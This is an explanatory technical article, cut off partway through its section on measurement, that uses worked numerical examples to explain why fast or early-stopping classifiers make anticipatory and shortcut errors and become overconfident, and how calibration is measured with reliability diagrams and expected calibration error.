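# Anticipatory errors and overconfidence in fast automated classifiers

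## What it means for a classifier to decide too early

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, abusive posts, or pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Many classifiers have to be quick, so some give a label before all the data has arrived, some stop their calculation partway, and some rely on whatever is easiest to detect. Any of these shortcuts can produce a wrong label, and the classifier can still give that label a probability of 95%. Confident errors matter most in medicine, policing and driving, where somebody may act on the label at once.

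### From features to a label

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the input. Suppose a program sorts photographs of farm animals into cow, horse and sheep, using two features, whether the animal has visible horns (1 or 0) and the share of the picture that is green. For each category the program has two weights, set during training on photographs that people had labelled. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. If the cow weights are 2 for horns and 2 for green, a horned animal in a half-green picture scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 for cow. With weights of 0.5 and 1 for horse, and −0.5 and 1 for sheep, the same picture scores 1 for horse and 0 for sheep. A neural network passes the input through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each, and forms most of its features in those layers.

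The program then turns the scores into probabilities, usually with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score for category $k$. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. The probabilities are therefore 84.4% for cow, 11.4% for horse and 4.2% for sheep. The confidence of the classifier is the probability that it attaches to the label it gives, in this case 84.4%.

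A program that must always answer gives the category with the highest probability. Engineers often add a threshold so that the program gives a label only when its probability is high enough, which is called selective prediction. If the label "cow" has a probability between 80% and 90%, the program gives it at a threshold of 80% but withholds it at 90%, and a person can look at the photograph instead. In a fast classifier, the threshold can also serve as the stopping rule, which determines when the program stops gathering input or computing and gives its label.

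### What a confidence of 80% ought to mean

Softmax does not guarantee that a label with 84% confidence has an 84% chance of being right. If training had doubled every weight in the example, the scores would be 6, 2 and 0, and the label would still be "cow", but the confidence would be 98%. Whether a confidence is accurate depends on how often labels given that confidence are correct.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the standard with 100 labels that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be right. Confidence that matches the frequency of being right in this way is calibrated. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the label, $Y$ for the true category and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

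$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example when it assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 labels but only 60 are correct. Researchers often summarize the gap between confidence and accuracy in one number, the expected calibration error.

The definition of overconfidence applies to groups of labels. A single label is either right or wrong, so only a confidence of 0 or 1 could match it exactly, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. One confident mistake therefore does not prove overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets one in ten labels wrong when its confidence is 90%.

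Calibrated confidence can also be useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, describes a spam filter for a mailbox in which 60% of the messages are spam. A filter that assigns every message a 60% probability of spam is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate spam from legitimate mail.

The 60% in that example is a base rate, which is how common a category is among the cases examined. Base rates strongly affect false alarms, which are positive labels on cases outside the category. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. In a hospital where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia, it raises 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 82%. In a screening programme where 100 of 10,000 people have pneumonia, it raises 90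 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision drops to 15%. If the same classifier attached 82% confidence to every alarm, that figure would be calibrated in the hospital but far too high in the screening programme.

### Three senses of "fast"

A classifier can be fast because it labels a sequence of measurements before the sequence has ended, which is called early classification. Renault and Cornuéjols (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, describe the problem as a choice at every time step between waiting for another measurement and giving a label based on the measurements so far. Once the program gives a label, it ignores everything that arrives later. Wrong labels and delay both carry a penalty, and the aim is to keep the sum of the two low. A common stopping rule is to give the label as soon as the highest probability passes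 a fixed threshold. They report that this rule is competitive despite its simplicity.

An early label is appealing because it leaves time to act on the event, for example by sounding an alarm or applying a car's brakes. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) give both examples in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, but they doubt that any published method would work outside the laboratory. They argue that the problem is vaguely defined, which hides assumptions that will lead to large numbers of false alarms and missed cases even when test results look nearly perfect.

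A classifier can also stop before its computation is complete, even when it has its whole input from the start. An early-exit network is a neural network with small classifiers attached to intermediate layers, so it can give a label before reaching the final layer. According to *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), it usually stops at the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold. This reduces the average amount of computation because easy inputs go through only a few layers, while hard ones go through more.

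People use "early" more loosely for a classifier that has all the evidence available but relies on the easiest features. It may run every layer on the complete input and save no time, but it ignores the harder evidence. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position and ignored shape.

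Position in that experiment is a shortcut feature, meaning that it goes with the category in the training data but does not define it. Green is also a shortcut feature in the farmyard example. A horse with no horns in an entirely green field scores 2 for cow and 1 for horse, so the program labels it a cow. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's base rate of pneumonia.

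### What waiting can repair

An anticipatory error is a wrong label that a classifier gives on partial input or partial computation, when it would have been right had it continued. A shortcut error is a wrong label caused by relying on a shortcut feature, and it can occur even when the classifier has all the input. The difference matters, for example, for a hypothetical hospital monitor that reads a patient's heart rate for ten minutes and labels the patient "stable" or "deteriorating". In the hospital that supplied the training data, the sickest patients wore one model of sensor, and every recording includes the model number.

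| Patient | Label at minute 3 | Label at minute 10 | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, but has just climbed the stairs | Deteriorating (wrong) | Stable (right) | Cures an anticipatory error |
| Stable, wearing the sensor model used for the sickest | Deteriorating (wrong) | Deteriorating (wrong) | None: a shortcut error |
| Deteriorating, and the sensor works loose at minute 8 | Deteriorating (right) | Stable (wrong) | Spoils a right label |
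| Deteriorating, with no change in heart rate yet | Stable (wrong) | Stable (wrong) | None: the evidence is missing |

The climb raised the first patient's heart rate for only a few minutes, so the rest of the recording corrects the label. More recording doesn't help the patient with the misleading sensor, because the model number is the same at minute 10 as at minute 3. To expose that error, an engineer has to change the sensor but keep the same patient, much as Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars without changing their shape.

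A later label is not always better, as the loose sensor shows. Networks can also go from right to wrong when nothing is wrong with the input. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) uses the word "overthinking" for networks that reach a right answer at an early layer and then lose it. So a label is not an error just because it is early, and an early error is anticipatory only if continuing would have corrected it.

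"Anticipatory error" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term in machine learning, but researchers use several related terms. Those who study early-exit networks write about premature exits. *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) defines a "Premature Exiting Rate" as how often a network stops when its early label is wrong. This rate covers more than anticipatory errors because it includes inputs that the full network would also misclassify. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* calls an input "futile" if no exit can classify it correctly.

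For language models that write out their reasoning before answering, *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses "premature commitment" for cases where the wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and keeps it to the end. The model commits early in these cases but still finishes its reasoning. In early classification, Renault and Cornuéjols assign a wrong label the same misclassification cost whether it comes early or late. The terminology for shortcuts is also loose. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers have generally used "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally.

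### Counterparts in people

Doctors have long called a similar error premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis early and then giving little thought to alternatives. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that several studies, including a well-known analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, found it to be the most common cognitive cause of physicians' mistakes.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but irrelevant finding, such as an old operation for prostate cancer in a patient who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. The students' average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the distraction and 0.11 when it came at the start. They also read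 faster when it came at the start, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49 without it, which fits the idea that they had already settled on an answer. When the distraction came at the end, accuracy was 0.17 and reading time did not differ significantly from the undistracted cases. A misleading cue can apparently lower accuracy without making students read faster, which is closer to a shortcut error than to an anticipatory one.

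The evidence for closure is suggestive at best. The researchers told the students to work as quickly as possible and said that first impressions are often correct, which they concede may have enlarged the effect. They also note that students who kept reading only to confirm a first guess might produce the same reading times.

The word "anticipatory" comes from reaction-time research. In these experiments a person presses a button when a signal appears, and some presses come too soon to be a response to it. *Equivalent Behavioral Facilitation to Tactile Cues in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* counts a press as anticipatory if it comes before the target sound or within 100 milliseconds after it. *Attentional Bias for Cues Signaling Punishment and Reward in Adolescents* uses a cut-off of 125 milliseconds. *On the selection of endogenous and exogenous signals* uses 200, because responses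 between 150 and 200 milliseconds were correct 62% of the time, while those between 200 and 250 were correct 84% of the time.

Early decisions by classifiers differ from those by people in several ways. A button press before the signal contains no information about the signal, whereas an early classifier has part of its input and may have good grounds for its label. Al Essa and colleagues attribute premature closure to a physician's confidence in a first hypothesis, followed by less effort on the rest of the case. A classifier instead stops when a number crosses a threshold, which an engineer can change. An engineer can also run the same classifier on the same input with and without the early stop to see whether an error was anticipatory. A student would remember the case, so Al Essa and colleagues had to compare different students on each version of a case and infer closure from reading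 times.

Engineers also borrow psychologists' division of thought into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Roitman, who bases a guide on this division, calls it a conceptual analogy and does not claim that networks work like minds. Psychologists dispute whether speed, effort and awareness go together as consistently as the two labels suggest.

### Why error and overconfidence are separate faults

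A classifier can be wrong often and still have calibrated confidence. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence, a user knows to treat its labels as weak hints. A classifier can also be right often and still be overconfident, as when 95% of its labels are correct but it reports 99.9% confidence in all of them. Doubling the weights in the farmyard example raised the confidence without changing the label, so overconfidence can grow even when the classifier makes no more errors.

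Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Such overconfidence is common but not inevitable. Lane cites later work in which some recent designs were among the best calibrated.

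The two faults do the most damage together, because most safeguards depend on the classifier reporting low confidence when it may be wrong. Guo and colleagues write that a diagnostic network should pass a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low, and that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear. Suppose a diagnostic classifier gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a doctor reviews every case below 80% confidence. If 80 of the errors fall below that threshold, the doctor has a chance to catch them, and the other 20 go unreviewed. If all 100 errors have confidence above 90%, they all go unreviewed, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same. Overconfidence may also make people less careful. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) suggests that a radiologist who sees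 90% beside a malignant label may follow up the case less closely, though it presents this as a plausible risk, not a measured effect.

Fast classifiers also often use the same confidence score to decide when to stop computing and whether the result needs checking. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) uses the phrase "fake confidence" for inputs on which a network's early exits give high confidence to the wrong category. If the thresholds for stopping and for skipping review are both 80%, an early exit that gives a wrong label 95% confidence ends the computation that might have corrected it, and the label also avoids review.

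## Theory: why quick decisions can be both wrong and confident

Statisticians showed in the 1940s that a program can decide quickly, stopping as soon as its confidence reaches a threshold, and still keep its errors to a chosen level, as long as it weighs each piece of evidence correctly when computing that confidence. Real classifiers often weigh evidence incorrectly, and theory explains several ways this happens.

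### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a stopping rule for choosing between two categories. Suppose a monitor must label a patient "deteriorating" or "stable" from readings that arrive one at a time. For each reading, the program works out how much more probable that reading is for a deteriorating patient than for a stable one. It takes the natural logarithm of this ratio and adds it to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

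$$\lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{deteriorating})}{p(x_i \mid \text{stable})}$$

The program gives the label "deteriorating" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "stable" when it falls to a lower one. It takes another reading if the total is between the two. For error rates of 5% in both categories, the thresholds are ±log(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94.

The threshold works because every run of readings that ends in the label "deteriorating" is at least 19 times as probable for a deteriorating patient as for a stable one. The chance of getting that label is the sum of the probabilities of these runs, so it is also at least 19 times as high for a deteriorating patient. Since that patient's chance can't exceed 100%, a stable patient's chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%. The same argument gives a limit on missed cases, and together the two limits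 keep the average of the two error rates at or below 5%.

Suppose 70% of readings are high in deteriorating patients and 30% in stable ones. A high reading adds 0.85 to the total and a low one subtracts 0.85, so the program stops when one kind leads by four. The total is then 3.39, a little past the threshold, and only 3.3% of the labels are wrong. The program needs 9.3 readings on average, while one that always took the same number of readings and went with the majority would need 19 to be as accurate. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) credits Wald and his colleagues with proving that the test minimizes the average number of readings for given error rates when the readings are independent and all follow the same distribution.

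The 5% applies to each category separately, so precision still depends on the base rate. To report a calibrated confidence, the program has to multiply the odds before any reading by the ratio of 19. If one patient in ten is deteriorating, odds of 1 to 9 become about 2.1 to 1, and the confidence should be 68%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Wald's guarantee holds only if the running total is the real log-likelihood ratio. Suppose each reading comes from two sensors on the same finger that always agree, but the program treats them as independent. It then counts every piece of evidence twice. When the program's total reaches 2.94, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, the real total is 1.47, and the real odds are about 4.4 to 1. With equal base rates, 81% of the labels are right, although the program reports 95%.

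Double counting has a worse effect on a program that can stop early than on one that can't. With a fixed set of readings, doubling the total leaves its sign unchanged, so the label stays the same and only the confidence is wrong. With a threshold as the stopping rule, the program also stops sooner, after about a third as many readings as it should have taken. If it had continued until the real total reached 2.94 in either direction, about 77% of its wrong labels would have become right, and fewer than 1% of its right labels would have become wrong. Most of its errors are therefore anticipatory. (These figures assume that each reading adds little, so that the total stops almost exactly on the threshold.)

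Correlated readings alone do not invalidate the test. Ebihara and colleagues explain that Wald needed independence only to ensure that the test ends and to make the ratio easier to calculate. The limits on the error rates still hold if the program computes the ratio correctly for dependent readings. They use a neural network to estimate the ratio, allowing each reading to depend on a chosen number of earlier ones. In the simplest case, it adds the evidence from each overlapping pair of neighbouring readings and subtracts the evidence from any reading that belongs to two pairs, so that each reading counts once. It also corrects for the base rate. Wald's guarantee doesn't cover errors in this estimate.

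Naive Bayes classifiers double-count correlated evidence because they multiply the evidence from all features as though the features were independent within each category. This assumption lets them train and run with little computation. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a stock phrase of five words is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If the five words always occur together, a message containing the phrase has 4 to 1 odds of being spam, or a probability of 80%. A naive Bayes filter counts each word separately, so it calculates odds of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

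The label in this example is "spam" either way, and naive Bayes classifiers often choose the right category despite poor probabilities. But the label can be wrong when other evidence points the opposite way. Suppose the sender is in the user's address book, which is 20 times as common for legitimate mail as for spam and independent of the phrase. The real odds of spam are now 4 to 20, so the message is 83% likely to be legitimate. The filter calculates odds of 1,024 to 20 and labels the message "spam" with 98% confidence.

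Assuming independence can also make a classifier underconfident, as when a naive Bayes classifier uses two features that are weak evidence separately but strong evidence together.

### Stopping at the first high score

A program that checks its score after every reading has many chances to catch the score when it happens to be high. Whether this makes an early label overconfident depends on what the score takes into account.

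Stopping at a high score leaves the score calibrated if, after each reading, the score is the true probability of the category given everything seen so far. Of the cases that stop at reading 5 with a score of 90%, for example, 90% belong to the category, because the decision to stop used only what the program had already seen, and the score takes all of that into account. The same is true of cases that stop with that score at any other reading, and therefore of all of them together.

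Rouder (2014) illustrates the result with a simulation. According to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), each of 40,000 runs continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample reached 25. A plot of observed against computed odds looked the same as for samples of fixed size. However, the simulated data followed the assumptions behind the computed odds. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the prior probabilities must not depend on when sampling stops, a condition that several standard methods violate.

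Many classifiers instead score each reading, or each short window of readings, on its own. Suppose 10% of cases are real, and each reading raises an alarm in 90% of real cases and in 1 in 90 of the others. Taking one reading from each of 10,000 cases gives 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 90% confidence in each alarm is calibrated. The other 9,000 readings include 100 from real cases, so a score of 1.1% is calibrated for a reading without an alarm.

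Suppose the program now takes up to 20 readings of each case and stops at the first alarm. The readings are independent once the category is fixed.

| Reading with the first alarm | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 3 | 9 | 98 | 8% |
| 4 to 20 | 1 | about 1,500 | under 0.1% |
| Any | 1,000 | about 1,800 | 36% |

Almost every real case raises its alarm within three readings, while false alarms continue at nearly 100 per reading. The program reports 90% confidence at every alarm, but only about 36% of the cases that ever raise an alarm are real. A score based on all the readings so far would be 48% for a first alarm at reading 2 and 8% for one at reading 3, because the earlier readings without an alarm make a real case less likely. With that score, a program with a 90% threshold would keep taking readings.

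Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, make the difference precise. Each forecast in a sequence can be calibrated on its own, or it can be calibrated given all the earlier forecasts as well. If the sequence meets the stricter condition, the scores form a martingale, meaning that the expected next score always equals the present one:

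$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_1, \dots, p_t] = p_t$$

The scores in the alarm example fail this test. After a score of 90%, the next reading raises an alarm 81% of the time, so the average next score is 73%. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, propose a similar check for medical risk scores, which groups patients by their present score and tests whether the average change at the next stage is close to zero. They note that the martingale property holds for the true risk, which a fitted model only approximates. Passing the check also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a program that gave every patient the same wrong risk at every stage would pass.

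The 36% figure depends heavily on the readings being independent. If false alarms come from a lasting trait, such as an unusually fast resting pulse, the same few patients set them off repeatedly, and fewer patients ever have one. In the extreme case, where every reading repeats the first, 90% of the cases with an alarm are real. The example also assumes that each case stays in one category, but a hospital patient may begin to deteriorate at reading 15. Hospital software that recalculates a risk score at intervals is similar, but its precision has to be measured from hospital records.

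### When waiting is worth its price

Even a perfectly calibrated program makes some anticipatory errors, because correcting them can cost more than it saves. Foo and Chang write the choice as a comparison at every stage $t$. With $X_t$ for the patient's current risk, $\ell(X_t)$ for the expected loss from acting on it now, and $c_t$ for the cost of another test, the lowest expected total cost $V_t$ is

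$$V_t = \min\{\ell(X_t),\; c_t + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t]\}.$$

Suppose missing a disease causes a loss of 9 units and treating a healthy patient causes a loss of 1. Treatment is then worthwhile above a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For a patient with a 6% risk, the better immediate choice is not to treat, at an expected loss of 9 × 0.06 = 0.54. A perfect test is worth doing if it adds a loss of 0.3, but not if it adds 0.6. A doctor who rightly skips the test in the second case will still miss the disease in 6% of such patients, and the test would have found it.

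An overconfident score distorts this comparison. If the program reports a risk of 2% for the same patient, the expected loss from stopping appears to be only 0.18, so the program skips even the test that costs 0.3. Overconfidence therefore causes some anticipatory errors as well as hiding them.

Foo and Chang applied their framework to four public medical datasets and found that waiting for more information was justified in some, while an earlier decision was preferable in others. The patients had already received their tests, and the researchers constructed the stages for at least three of the datasets, so the results illustrate the method but don't show when a hospital should stop testing.

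*Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) treats early classification as a special case of this problem. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the expected benefit of the next measurement, but some stopping rules learned from data are meant to estimate it.

### Scores that grow without limit

The examples so far assume that someone knows how probable each reading is in each category. A trained classifier has to learn its weights from labelled examples, and the usual training method can inflate its scores.

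Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. In the farmyard example, the classifier gave "cow" a probability of 84% for the horned animal, so the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cow. Doubling the weights raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.02, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. If the classifier already labels every training example correctly, multiplying all the weights by a number greater than 1 always reduces the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

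Logistic regression, the two-category version of the farmyard program, converts one weighted sum into a probability. Data is separable when some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier proofs that on such data logistic regression has no finite solution, and that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes the weights grow without limit. The output then approaches a sudden step from 0 to 1. Such a classifier is overconfident if the features leave real doubt about the category.

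A single misclassified example is enough to stop the weights from growing without limit. If the animal is really a horse, doubling the weights raises the loss on that example from 2.17 to 4.02, because the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Large neural networks can often memorize their whole training set, including the odd cases, and then no misclassified example remains to limit the scores. In practice, engineers limit the growth by stopping training after a finite time, and often also by penalizing large weights. High confidence is also harmless when the categories really are distinct. Training therefore tends to push a network towards overconfidence, but how far depends on the data, the training time and the weight penalty.

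### Overconfidence in a correct model

Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues found overconfidence in logistic regression under conditions that ought to suit it. They generated the labels from a logistic model, so the classifier had exactly the right form, and supplied many more examples than features. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, they proved that for every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1,

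$$p - \mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f}(X) = p) \approx C_p \, \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0,$$

where $\hat{f}(X)$ is the probability that the fitted classifier gives to category 1. The left side is the amount of overconfidence. It is always positive in this setting, and it halves when the number of examples doubles.

The classifier is overconfident because its fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. They tend to be too large overall, and their proportions are slightly wrong. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, and the fitted one is 10% longer and points about 18 degrees away. By Bai and colleagues' formula, when this classifier reports 90%, it is right about 87% of the time. The extra length contributes to this gap by exaggerating every score, and the wrong direction contributes by making part of each score irrelevant to the category.

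In simulations with 100 features, the researchers fitted the model to between 400 and 10,000 examples. It was overconfident every time, and more so with fewer examples.

The proof assumes that features are independent and normally distributed, that large weights are not penalized, and that the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples grows, classical theory predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely and that both shrink toward zero. Bai and colleagues also constructed a model that uses a different curve to turn scores into probabilities and is slightly underconfident for predictions between 50% and 51%. They did find overconfidence in logistic regression on ordinary photographs, which do not satisfy their assumptions. Overconfidence may well occur where the proof's assumptions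 don't hold, but an engineer can't use the formula to determine how overconfident a particular classifier is.

### Confidence far from the training data

Both of these results concern cases like those in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more extreme result for unfamiliar inputs. ReLU is a common non-linear step in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of weighted sums and ReLU steps divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input.

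Multiplying all of an input's values by a larger and larger number eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From there on, the gap between any two scores generally grows or shrinks in proportion to the multiplier, and in almost every direction the confidence approaches 100%. For example, if there are two categories and the gap grows by 0.5 with each unit of distance, then at 2 units the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At 20 units the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the input is far less like anything in the training data.

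The theorem requires that no two categories have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The theorem doesn't rule out low confidence on moderately unusual inputs either, because it sets no fixed distance for "far". A recording cut off at minute 3 may be unusual compared with the complete recordings a network was trained on, but the theorem doesn't show that the network will be overconfident about it.

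Where the theorem applies, withholding labels below a confidence threshold can't catch these inputs, because the classifier's confidence on them is high. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't stop confidence from approaching 100% but only delays it. Hein and colleagues show that in radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance from the training examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from all of those examples. For ordinary image networks, they propose adding noise images during training and penalizing any confident label on them. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on inputs unlike the training images, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The method doesn't guarantee low confidence on every unfamiliar image.

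### Why training favours easy features

Training also influences which features a classifier relies on. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so if a shortcut feature and a defining feature predict the training labels equally well, the loss does not favor the defining one. In the star and moon experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the network could have used either position or shape. The feature a network learns in such a case depends on which one lowers the loss sooner.

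A classifier can learn to rely mostly on an easy feature even when a fainter one predicts the label equally well. Suppose a logistic regression sorts cows from horses using the background, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a faint signal for horns, which is +0.1 when they are present and −0.1 when they are absent. In the training photographs, every cow has horns and stands on grass, and every horse is hornless and stands on sand. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the background weight grows ten times as fast as the horn weight. Since the background value is also ten times as large, the background contributes 100 times as much to the score.

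More training doesn't change these proportions. Each step is also proportional to the gap between the classifier's probability and the correct answer, so as the background makes the classifier more confident, the steps shrink and it learns little more about horns. Suppose training stops when the confidence on every training photograph is 99%. In a photograph of a cow on sand, the background then gives a strong signal for "horse" and the horns give a tiny one for "cow". The classifier labels it "horse" with 98.9% confidence, almost the same as for the photographs it gets right.

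This is a shortcut error, and the classifier makes it with high confidence because the shortcut feature is as clear in the new photograph as it was in training. Rescaling the two features to the same size would give them equal weights, and the cow on sand would get a probability of 50%. Adding photographs of cows on sand to the training set would help more, because relying on the background would then raise the loss.

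The calculation is exact only for this model, with weights that start at zero and ordinary gradient descent. A deep network forms its own features during training, so "easy" has no single measure. It may mean that a signal is strong, or that it takes only a few layers to extract. Other training methods change the weights at different relative speeds. The calculation makes shortcut learning plausible in deep networks, but only an experiment can show whether a particular network relies on a shortcut.

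A penalty for delay also favors classifiers that use whatever information is available first. In the earlier hospital example, the sickest patients wear one model of sensor. Suppose a classifier that reads the model number at minute 1 is right 90% of the time, and one that waits for the heart-rate pattern at minute 10 is right 98% of the time. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.01 for each minute, the average total penalty is 0.11 using the model number and 0.12 using the heart rate. Training that minimizes this total will therefore produce a classifier that uses the model number. In another hospital, where sensor model is unrelated to illness and the model-number classifier is right only half the time, its average penalty rises to 0.51, while the penalty for the heart-rate classifier is still 0.12.

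## How early errors and overconfidence are measured

To measure overconfidence, an engineer runs the classifier on test cases with known categories and compares its confidence with how often it is right. To measure anticipatory errors, the engineer must run it again on the same cases with all the input and computation, and see which wrong early labels change to the right ones.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

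A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To make one, an engineer sorts the classifier's labels for the test cases into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculates the average confidence and the share of correct labels in each bin. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many labels each bin holds, so a point far below the diagonal could represent half the test cases or only three of them.

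The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the labels:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the total number of labels, and bin $m$ holds $n_m$ labels with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 65% confidence, of which 65 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the labels, so the ECE is 0.075. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

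The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time at 65% confidence and 95% of the time at 95% confidence, the ECE would still be 0.075, but the classifier would be underconfident. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the calibration error of a two-category classifier exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. A report on overconfidence should give both parts.

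### What an average hides

Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels at 95% confidence and 95 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Of those cases, 80 were easy, and the classifier got them all right. It decided the other 20 early and got 15 right, or 75%. It was overconfident by 20 points on the early cases and underconfident by 5 points on the easy ones. The two errors cancel in the ECE because there are four times as many easy cases.

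A calibrated classifier can also be overconfident for some cases and underconfident for others that share the same confidence score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 60% probability of cancer to a group of patients in which everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of another subgroup does. Nobody can observe the true probability for a single patient, so the researchers divided cases with the same score into regions with similar features and compared the regions. This gives a minimum estimate of the variation, because patients within a region may also differ. They found such variation in modern image and language networks, especially under distribution shift.

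To check early decisions, the engineer can divide the cases by when the classifier stopped and draw one reliability diagram for labels given in the first minute and another for later labels. In the example above, the early diagram would show the 20-point gap.

Dividing the results by category can also expose hidden errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers of clinical conditions and found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative one, whether it used 5, 15, 20 or 50 bins. But the results have to be grouped by the label the classifier gave. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 100 patients "healthy" at 80% confidence, and 20 of them are ill. The label is wrong for all 20 ill patients, so grouping by true condition would make even a calibrated classifier look badly overconfident.

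### How the choice of bins changes the answer

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose 50 labels have 82% confidence and 46 of them are right, while another 50 have 98% confidence and 44 are right. In a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. With separate bins for 80–90% and 90–100%, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10.

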